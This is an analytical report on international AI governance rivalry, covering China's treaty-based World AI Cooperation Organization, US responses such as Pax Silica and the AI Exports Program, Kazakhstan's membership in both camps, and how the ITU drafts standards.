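The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty-based body in Shanghai, is China's attempt to build something more permanent than its workshops for foreign officials, which it could end at any time. Twenty-nine states signed the treaty on 16 July 2026 and 38 had signed by mid-August, but in November China was still preparing the organisation to open. China also has to explain why it needs such a body when it tells other governments that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules.

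### From proposal to signature

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual technology fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to make AI development and governance more open and equitable, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted it on 1 November at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit. At least five APEC members have since signed the treaty: China, Russia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam.

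In June 2026 Chinese officials announced that they were speeding up preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Yet before the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

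Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin as Russia's signatory, but *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev.

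WAICO is the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI with its own treaty. China calls it the first intergovernmental organisation on AI without that qualification, but governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The partnership has no treaty and now works within the OECD.

### The Shanghai conference and its chair's statement

The 2026 World AI Conference opened the day after the signing and lasted until 20 July. Xi spoke at the opening, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended. The conference ended with a 15-point text, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, which the Chinese news site Jiemian published in full. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting. Participants do not sign it, so it shows what China wanted on record but does not prove that the other delegations agreed.

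Several points concern safety, and they are more specific than China's 2024 resolution at the UN:

- Leading AI companies should develop models with prudence and equip them with "necessary guardrails".
- AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, and people must be able to trace what they did.
- Governments should set up crisis and emergency mechanisms "on a global scale" against terrorist and criminal use of AI.
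- AI must always remain under human control.

In the statement, China also supported the UN's central role, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and expressed concern about the fragmentation of AI governance. It proposed considering international trade rules for AI and making it easier for countries to accept one another's standards.

None of the 15 points gives a task to WAICO, which appears in a separate closing paragraph as a body that will help countries of the Global South develop, use and govern AI. So China called for guardrails and emergency mechanisms in the same week that it founded WAICO, but did not ask WAICO to work on them.

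The training places and application centres that Xi offered in Shanghai, including 5,000 training places, are promises by China, and WAICO's treaty does not appear to make them obligations. China's planning agency also published its own action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. WAICO may eventually run some of these programmes, but China could deliver all of them without it.

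### What the treaty provides

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be publicly available. When China's legislature ratified it, Xinhua published the one-sentence decision without the treaty attached. Official summaries are therefore the main evidence. The most detailed is a Xinhua report of 19 July, which lists the subjects the treaty covers but gives few of its rules.

| Subject | What China has disclosed |
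|---|---|
| Purpose | To promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer its development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
| Organs | The treaty sets out an organisational structure, but the summaries do not describe it |
| Voting | The treaty contains a decision-making procedure; the summaries mention only sovereign equality and consultation |
| Funding | Nothing |
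| Membership | Open to all countries, which remain free to cooperate with anyone else |
| Entry into force | Nothing about how many states must ratify |
| Relation to the UN | An independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and will explore cooperation with the UN |

The rules that would show who controls WAICO have not been disclosed. Developing countries could outvote China if each state has one vote, but China would probably dominate if votes depend on contributions. Sovereign equality suggests one vote per state, but "consultation" could mean deciding by consensus, which would give every member, including China, a veto. Funding could matter more than the voting rules, because a state that pays for most of an organisation can influence it without winning votes.

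WAICO's work plan has three parts, according to Xinhua. The first and most important is to build capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. The third is to support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. But the work plan includes no testing of models or reporting of incidents.

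Xinhua adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. The treaty seems to bind members mainly to obligations within the organisation, such as following its procedures and perhaps paying fees, so a government could probably join without changing any of its AI policies.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Reuters counted 10 African and 12 Asian founders at the signing, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. These add up to 28, so China must be the 29th founder. *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) also includes China in the total. Eight more states signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and the state broadcaster CCTV list them.

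| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ten states, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia | China and 12 others, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |

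That makes 37 signatories. A thirty-eighth state had signed by mid-August, when ChinaTechNews reported the new total without naming the state. China's foreign ministry still gave the total as 38 on 9 November, according to 曹 and 孙. Membership therefore seems to have stopped growing after the first month, unless the ministry counted only founding members.

The United States, Canada, Australia and the countries of Western Europe did not sign in July. Neither did Mexico, Argentina, Chile or Colombia, so Brazil is the only large Latin American economy among the founders named so far. News reports name only some of the African and Asian founders, so it is harder to tell which countries there stayed out. The reports do not make clear whether Zambia, which co-chairs the Group of Friends with China, is a member. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica.

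Speakers at a closed meeting on 23 July, described by Tanner and colleagues, remarked that WAICO had "no Western and few African participants". It had no Western participants, but "few African" is misleading. African states made up about a third of the founders on 16 July, more than their 28 per cent share of UN membership. The speakers may have meant that few senior African politicians signed; none of the five foreign signatories whom China's ministry named was African. Most African governments have not joined, though, and the known members include only 13 of the continent's 54 states.

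### Signature and ratification

China's legislature voted to ratify the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the treaty, according to Vesti. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification but can let a government avoid a parliamentary vote.

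Of the 38 founding states that have signed, only two appear to have given their final consent by early December. This does not show that the other 36 have lost interest, since slow ratification is normal after less than five months.

Russia's decree requires its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, so China appears to be the treaty's depositary, the party that keeps the official record of who has joined. The role is mostly clerical, and host countries often fill it.

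ChinaTechNews wrote in August that WAICO had set up its secretariat in Shanghai. But in November, China's foreign ministry still spoke of preparations and promised to get the organisation running, so any secretariat is probably a preparatory office.

### Why China went outside the UN

In October 2023 China backed talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, and less than two years later it proposed its own. Chinese officials have not described this as a change of policy, and they present WAICO as a response to the Global South. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in November that AI governance was fragmented, lagged behind the technology and gave developing countries too little representation.

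China also had practical reasons to set up WAICO outside the UN. The UN's two AI bodies have no budget of their own, so they cannot run training centres or build computing infrastructure. A new UN agency would need money from the regular budget, to which the United States is the largest assessed contributor, and Washington had already objected to the Scientific Panel. Outside the UN, China could choose the headquarters, write the first draft of the treaty and invite governments that were likely to accept it. WAICO may also serve as a fallback if the General Assembly lets the Panel and the Dialogue lapse.

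Beijing responds to the charge of inconsistency by saying that WAICO and the UN complement each other. Governments would discuss rules at the UN, while WAICO would carry out projects and support UN goals. China's conduct so far fits this account. It voted for the Panel's members, took part in the Global Dialogue and supported both in the chair's statement.

The division of labour is less clear in the treaty's purposes, which include "global governance" as well as cooperation. Economic Daily also complains that developing countries lack a voice in making rules, and a training organisation would not give them one. WAICO would have to take positions on rules or standards to solve that problem, which is work that China says belongs mainly at the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, already describes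 the founding as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

Guterres's attendance at the signing helped China present WAICO as compatible with the UN, and it shows that he did not regard the organisation as hostile. But the UN did not join WAICO, and his attendance could not commit the General Assembly. According to Caixin Global's (2026) AI-generated digest of Caixin's report, he praised China's open-source models in his conference speech and called for common standards on testing and liability, based on international law. The digest mentions no endorsement of WAICO.

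Guterres also told the conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. WAICO is more likely to compete with these than with the Scientific Panel, because all three would need qualified trainers and money from donors. Any money China gives to WAICO would be unavailable to the UN fund. The competition could still benefit developing countries if it raised the total amount of help.

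### The charge that it is mostly display

Speakers at the July meeting called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than an organisation with clear commitments. They spoke anonymously and only a week after the signing, too soon for any new organisation to have much to show. But China's disclosures since then mostly support their view. Official accounts include no budget, project schedule or requirement that members meet any AI safety standard.

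The same lack of commitments helps explain why governments joined. Membership probably requires little of them, does not restrict their dealings with Washington and may bring training or investment. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. Both leaders treated WAICO as a possible source of benefits, and their interest may not last if the organization provides none.

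WAICO could have political effects even if it does little. Several participants in the July meeting worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps. WAICO's open membership and freedom to cooperate with others reduce that risk, but its lack of Western members increases it.

### The precedent of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

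The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), an earlier international organisation founded by China, overcame similar doubts. Xi proposed the Beijing-based development bank in October 2013. Fifty states signed its founding agreement in June 2015, and the agreement entered into force that December. The bank approved its first loans in June 2016. The Obama administration discouraged allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined anyway. A draft State Department letter now similarly discourages unnamed "duplicative initiatives".

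The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank financed some of its first projects jointly with older development banks and did not replace the World Bank. In 2018 it gained observer status at the UN General Assembly. This record is the best evidence for Beijing's claim that a Chinese-founded body can work alongside existing ones.

WAICO lacks the features that made the AIIB credible. The bank began with authorised capital of 100 billion dollars, and its published agreement sets out each member's shares and votes. China holds about a quarter of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions, which need three-quarters, but cannot pass anything alone. Western members had money at stake and pressed for environmental and financial standards. The bank also borrows from investors, who expect to see its accounts. WAICO has no Western members and no known capital, and it can organise training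 and exchanges without outside scrutiny.

### What would show that WAICO matters

The AIIB went from signature to its first loans in a year, so July 2027 is a fair date for a first assessment. Several things that outsiders can check would count as evidence:

- **Published rules.** The treaty's text would show how members vote, who pays and how many ratifications it needs.
- **A budget with several contributors.** If other members pay a meaningful share, they value the organisation. If China pays for everything, WAICO will be hard to distinguish from a Chinese aid programme.
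- **International staff.** Open recruitment and senior officials from several countries would make it more independent than a secretariat of seconded Chinese civil servants.
- **New projects.** A computing centre that several members can use would be a real addition. A course that China had already promised would not, even if it carried WAICO's name.
- **Standards that others adopt.** A WAICO test or technical specification would matter once regulators or companies outside China relied on it.
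- **A decision that China did not want.** If members could change a Chinese proposal or choose a project that Beijing opposed, WAICO would have some authority of its own.

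## How the United States pushes back against Chinese influence

The United States began trying to limit China's influence over AI governance well before WAICO existed. It votes against UN texts and appointments, withholds money, forms its own groups of friendly governments, and offers American technology on terms that exclude Chinese suppliers. In August 2026 the State Department was preparing to tell partners they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. So far the United States has been better at recruiting governments to its own groups than at blocking action at the UN.

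### The policy

President Trump launched the AI Action Plan, his administration's strategy for winning what it calls the AI race, on 23 July 2025. Its passage on countering Chinese influence in international governance says that too many AI efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and other bodies have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

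European governments wrote much of the regulation that the Trump administration dislikes, but they are also its most likely allies against Chinese surveillance standards. Diplomats who follow the administration's AI Action Plan therefore have to oppose these governments on regulation while seeking their support against China's standards. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes a related criticism in its title.

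The plan assumes that American officials will attend meetings and argue their case. Two months later, the White House's Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. These positions are compatible, since a delegate can attend a forum to keep it from gaining authority. But they lead to different behaviour, because a government that wants to shape a text sends negotiators early, while one that rejects the process can wait and vote against the result.

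In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that governance must be local (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", and argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

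Kratsios also contested China's definition of "sovereignty". Chinese diplomats define digital sovereignty partly as a country's right to choose its AI suppliers without pressure. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology while developing national companies, and said no country could realistically build everything itself. Both definitions appeal to governments that fear dependence, while encouraging them to buy from the country offering the definition.

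### Votes against and low-level attendance

Forcing a recorded vote takes almost no effort. It prevents supporters from claiming that every government agreed, and it gives American diplomats a response when others later cite the text. But it also shows how many governments disagree with Washington. In February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the Scientific Panel's members.

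The Russian draft of November 2026 drew far more opposition, with 57 votes against. But the EU, Britain and Canada had their own procedural objections and would probably have opposed it even without American encouragement. American opposition influences Assembly votes mainly when other governments already have reasons to vote the same way.

The United States can also show disapproval through the rank of the officials it sends. It took part in the Geneva Dialogue at what Tanner and colleagues call "the working level", through an adviser from Kratsios's office. Five months earlier, Kratsios himself had led the delegation to a summit in New Delhi that companies also attended. Sending an adviser lets the United States join the discussions without endorsing the UN process. But more than 60 ministers came to Geneva, and a White House adviser is poorly placed to bargain with them.

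### Unpaid dues and withdrawals

The United States is assessed 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any country, and China about 20 per cent. In early February 2026 the United States owed about $2.2 billion to that budget, more than 95 per cent of the total owed by all members. It paid roughly $160 million later that month.

Withholding dues gives Washington influence because the UN cannot borrow to replace the money, but it is a blunt way to influence AI policy. A cash shortage hurts the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which rely on Secretariat staff, as well as peace and humanitarian work that the administration says it wants the UN to concentrate on. Withholding dues also increases China's relative weight. If the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, China would supply about 26 per cent of the money the UN received. A country whose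 arrears reach two years of contributions can also lose its General Assembly vote, which the United States needs to oppose AI texts.

Trump went further on 7 January 2026, when he ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. For UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending American participation or funding as far as the law allowed. The list included the climate panel (IPCC) and the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), which also works on technology policy. It did not include the ITU, which is the UN's main technical agency, or the OECD, which produced the 2019 AI Principles, so the United States remained in both.

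Some of the departures are hard to reconcile with the aim of countering China. The list included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights on the internet and has issued statements on AI, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. China belongs to neither. Leaving them saved little money and removed the United States from places where it could organise opposition to censorship or offer an alternative to Chinese training.

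The administration is also withdrawing the United States from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on 31 December 2026. UNESCO produced the UN system's main text on AI ethics in 2021. The earlier US absence from the agency is the best available evidence of what the United States loses by leaving.

### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The initiative's members promise to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

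The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, along with Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries: Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina. These ten brought the total to 24, by Tanner and colleagues' count. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and create business for European companies. A government can share those aims without accepting American views on the UN. Italy became the 25th signatory in July.

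American funding is modest so far. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three cooperative agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, so the whole round cannot exceed $150 million. The funds come from an existing programme under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. They will pay for a system that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals so that customs officers can clear trusted shipments faster. Panama's ports will test it first. Faster clearance could give companies a practical reason to want their governments to take part.

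In November the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain, to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The ten countries agreed to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*). Fewer than half of Pax Silica's signatories joined. Others may sign later, but judging by this number, countries seem less willing to agree to controls on technology transfer than to investment.

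Pax Silica has drawn in countries that China also courts. At least nine signatories belong to the Group of 77: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Costa Rica and El Salvador each helped run the UN's AI process and evidently saw no conflict between that work and joining Pax Silica. Members also do not always vote with the United States. India and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration in mid-November and voted for the Russian draft at the UN little more than a week later.

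Critics call the Pax Silica partnership non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and question why Canada and Mexico are absent. Bean repeats these criticisms in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but still defends the partnership as the best-placed grouping of its kind. Having no binding duties probably helped it grow from seven governments to 25 signatories in about seven months, but also leaves Washington with little to enforce, which became awkward when Kazakhstan joined WAICO.

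### The AI Opportunity Partnership

The June summit also produced a statement on AI policy that governments could sign without joining Pax Silica. Thirty-five governments signed it, including the United States. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, sets out three priorities.

- **Regulation:** signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment".
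- **Supply chains:** they plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting "our AI stack" together to other countries. A stack is the full set of layers an AI service needs, from chips to applications.
- **Private industry:** they want to ease cross-border investment, expand access to computing power and develop trusted models, both open and closed.

The statement does not mention China, the UN, human rights or testing models for dangerous capabilities. It refers to safety only indirectly, in phrases about "secure and trusted" systems. The American-led UN resolution of March 2024 covered testing, privacy and human rights, so what Washington asks other governments to endorse has changed considerably.

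The wording of the Pax Silica AI declaration is softer than the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which describes the commitment as pro-growth policy over strict regulation. A government with a strict AI law could sign and maintain that its law encourages investment by making AI trustworthy. The signatories "plan", "seek" and "endeavor" to do things but do not promise to repeal any rule, and no clause prevents them from joining another AI organisation.

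### Export packages and subsidies

The American AI Exports Program is Washington's closest answer to Chinese training and infrastructure. A group of companies offers a foreign buyer a complete package, and the US government helps with finance and diplomacy. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin research institute, lists the components as hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. It also sets out the main conditions:

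- At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American-made.
- The models should come from companies that Americans own and control.
- Companies from, or controlled by, "countries of concern" may not take part.
- No package may include open-weight models from those countries, which rules out DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

Companies from other foreign countries may join a consortium, but according to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, its anchor members must be incorporated in the United States. The legal definition of countries of concern covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and China is the only serious competitor among them.

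The ban on Chinese open models could put off the buyers Washington wants most. The conditions apply to what a consortium supplies. Singapore, for example, could presumably buy a package and keep running its Qwen-based national model elsewhere, but it could not have the consortium build around that model. Kratsios promised in New Delhi that America would not pursue "vendor-lock-in". His National Champions Initiative is meant to fit partner countries' companies into the American stack, which partly supports the promise, but the exclusion of Chinese models limits it.

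Kratsios announced new AI programmes at four US agencies that finance or support development and exports, and at a new World Bank fund. He also announced a Tech Prosperity Corps, in which the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help buyers use AI in public services. He did not give funding amounts or the number of volunteers, whereas China has promised a specific number of training places, 5,000.

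In May 2026, senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, announced a bill to create a State Department office that would help allied governments buy American AI models, chips, telecoms equipment and cloud services, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*. The bill includes a $500 million fund. Reuters compares this with the record $213 billion that China put into its Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2025, but that figure covers roads, power plants and much else, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in AI spending. The fund's effect on buyers' decisions would be a fairer test. It would pay for only a small part of a large data centre, but it could cover the difference between a cheap Chinese cloud contract and a more expensive American one for quite a few ministries.

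### Reporting duties proposed in Congress

Other proposals would require the State Department to study what China and other adversaries do with AI. These studies would cost little and would not restrict anyone directly, but a published assessment would give diplomats evidence to use with other governments.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shaheen-Ricketts bill | Create the $500 million fund and a State Department office to run it | Announced on 19 May 2026 |
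| H.R. 7058, a House bill | Require assessments of the risks from foreign adversaries' malicious use of generative AI | Sent to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026 |
| Baumgartner amendment | Put the same kind of assessment into a larger House bill | Text dated 16 June 2026 |
| Draft House spending bill for 2027 | Require a State Department report on China's AI within 180 days and fund work on verification | Draft released by the House Appropriations Committee |

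None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HR 7058* (2026) showed no votes on the House bill after its referral. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The most detailed text is the amendment offered by Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Baumgartner, 2026) would require the Secretary of State to report within 180 days, and then every year for three years, on propaganda, hacking, surveillance and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The reports would also analyse what these trends imply for "United States and allied-led international norms and standards", and the unclassified part would go on a public website.

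That clause would make officials explain each year what norms the United States and its allies are trying to establish. The amendment also calls for promoting responsible state behaviour "in international fora", although the administration has been leaving such forums.

The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* reports that the draft spending bill would require the State Department to name leading Chinese companies, measure China's progress towards AI that can improve itself, and compare the two countries' approaches to safety. A separate initiative would develop "verification approaches for potential international agreements", meaning ways to check that a rival keeps its promises. At least some members of Congress therefore want the option of a deal on advanced AI, even though the White House rejects global governance.

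### The draft letter of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partners against joining China's rival organisation. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* (Martina, 2026) quotes several lines from the draft. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. That total seems to include the United States, so 34 governments would probably receive the letter.

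U.S. officials wrote in a draft that signing the Pax Silica declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with what Washington wanted. They urged governments to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways". The official doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative built to advance a competing vision.

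The draft was undated, and Martina could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. By early December there was no public sign that it had been sent, so the known reactions are to the leak. The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology and that such actions would "stifle global AI advances". Kazakhstan's embassy did not reply.

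The threat would be hard to enforce. The declaration is non-binding, so Kazakhstan has broken no legal duty, and Washington would have to make it choose by withholding things the US controls, such as invitations, project money or, in an extreme case, chip licences. Washington would also have to show that WAICO's expectations conflict with its own, which is difficult because WAICO seems to expect so little of its members.

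The ultimatum also has a diplomatic drawback. China argued in its July 2026 position paper that no country should be forced to take sides, and a month later the leak gave Chinese diplomats an example of such pressure. The political analyst Ian Bremmer approved of Pax Silica but doubted the ultimatum. In *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?*, Bremmer (2026) argues that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States and cannot be sure that Trump's policies will outlast him.

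Washington reasonably worries about sharing sensitive information or controlled technology with a government that also works closely with China. That worry would justify limiting some projects to the most trusted members, but it is a weaker reason to demand that a country leave an organisation whose main declared purpose is training.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June 2026. On 16 July, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke at the conference the next day. He sat beside Xi Jinping and began his speech in Mandarin.

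Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will help diversify the economy. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces where the country's AI technology comes from. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. The two main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by the American company Meta, and Google Cloud has agreed to operate a site in Astana, the capital. China also supplies parts of several layers of the technology.

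The United States has power over Kazakhstan's plans through export licences. The first supercomputer started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American licence. Madiyev also expects a planned data centre complex at Ekibastuz to hold 100,000 AI chips at a cost of $10 billion. Its developer is Firebird, an American partner of Nvidia. If Washington refused licences for those chips, Kazakhstan would have to scale the project back or look for Chinese substitutes.

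Using that power would also hurt American interests. Washington courted Kazakhstan for its critical minerals at a time when China has used its near-monopolies in some of them as leverage in the tariff war. Expulsion would put that supply at risk, and American companies could lose a large customer. It might also push Kazakhstan closer to China, with which it shares a long border. Vladimir Norov, a former foreign minister of neighbouring Uzbekistan, makes this argument for the whole region in *Between Washington and Beijing* (On Line Opinion, 2026), warning that demanding loyalty from Central Asia could give Beijing the advantage.

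Neither side had forced a decision by the autumn. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* found Kazakhstan still in both groups in mid-September, and RUSI confirmed this on 22 October. Business with the Americans continued after the leak. On 2 October Kazakhtelecom, the national telecoms company, and its partners signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local arm to build a data centre. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November. It may have declined, or the United States may not have asked. Washington could limit what Kazakhstan gains from Pax Silica, without expelling it, by reserving more sensitive agreements for a smaller group of countries.

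### Doubts about American supply

In June 2026, American restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models showed many governments that they could lose access to American technology at short notice. The warning to choose came two months later, and the Pax Silica summit followed within weeks. Helberg was therefore recruiting partners for an American technology ecosystem while some of them were asking whether they could rely on it. He defended a careful release of the most advanced models, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

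The partners signed anyway, but they hedged. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the EU stressed the importance of digital sovereignty after the Anthropic decision. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He also argued that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to keep its position, implying that the dependence is mutual. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, was blunter in a July commentary, published under a headline saying that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

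At Évian in mid-June, G7 leaders had discussed a fix, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). This might reassure close allies, but other countries would need Washington's approval to use the best models, and a country such as Kazakhstan would probably not be among the first to get it.

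China cannot present itself as a fully reliable supplier either, because it has drafted its own export controls. But a government that has already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. American companies also publish open models, which Kratsios promoted in New Delhi. Of everything the United States offers, these models would be the hardest to restrict with an order like the one in June.

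### Whether to engage or stay out

Supporters of staying out argue that a weak international body grows stronger when powerful states take it seriously. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters, so the UN cannot claim to govern AI without it. Full US participation would make the UN process more credible, and American negotiators might then have to accept compromises that other governments would later treat as commitments. Kratsios made part of this argument when he told governments to avoid international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

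The UN's AI bodies have so far drawn support despite the United States' lack of enthusiasm. The Assembly appointed the Panel by a wide margin, two Americans serve on it, and the co-chairs counted 163 delegations in Geneva. Lack of money has probably constrained both bodies more than lack of American approval.

Those who favour engagement reply that if the United States stays out of a forum, China is free to write the rules. The Biden administration made this argument about UNESCO, which the United States had left at the end of 2018. Officials said in 2023 that China was filling the gap, including on AI, and the United States rejoined that July.

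Yet UNESCO's record in those years does not fit the warning very well. Its members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. The text opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, practices for which Western governments often criticise China. European and other democratic states still took part, and China accepted the wording. China did not get the text it wanted, though it gave up little in practice because the recommendation is voluntary.

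American absence does less harm to U.S. interests when allies stay and want the same thing. Allies mostly share American aims on surveillance and human rights but often differ on regulation, so if the United States leaves the drafting to Europeans, it should expect texts with more rules than it likes. The 2024 resolutions suggest that engagement can influence even China's proposals. American diplomats wrote the first resolution, and China then copied its definition of trustworthy AI into its own.

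The risk of sending a junior delegation also depends on the meeting's purpose. It was small in Geneva, where governments had no text to negotiate, but could be greater in the consultations on "common understandings" before the second Dialogue. Delegations that take part can object to a phrase about the UN's central role or digital sovereignty until the others drop it, whereas a government that stays away can only reject the result after other governments have begun to quote it.

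## Technical standards bodies and their leadership

Attendance matters more in standards bodies than in most UN forums, because whoever sends engineers usually writes the first draft. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC are especially important for AI. Chinese companies and institutes now write many of the ITU's AI texts, although an American has led the agency since January 2023.

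### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. An assembly that meets every four years sets the topics, and study groups of experts write the texts, according to the foreword to an ITU (2025) publication. Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, handles much of the work on AI models and video surveillance.

A standard begins with a contribution, a written proposal from a government or a paying member company. If the study group accepts the proposal, it opens a work item and names editors, often from the organisation that made the proposal. The editors revise the text over several meetings, and participants settle most objections by rewording. Companies can argue at every stage but cannot cast formal votes, and only members can see the drafts, according to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) from ITIF, a Washington technology think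 tank.

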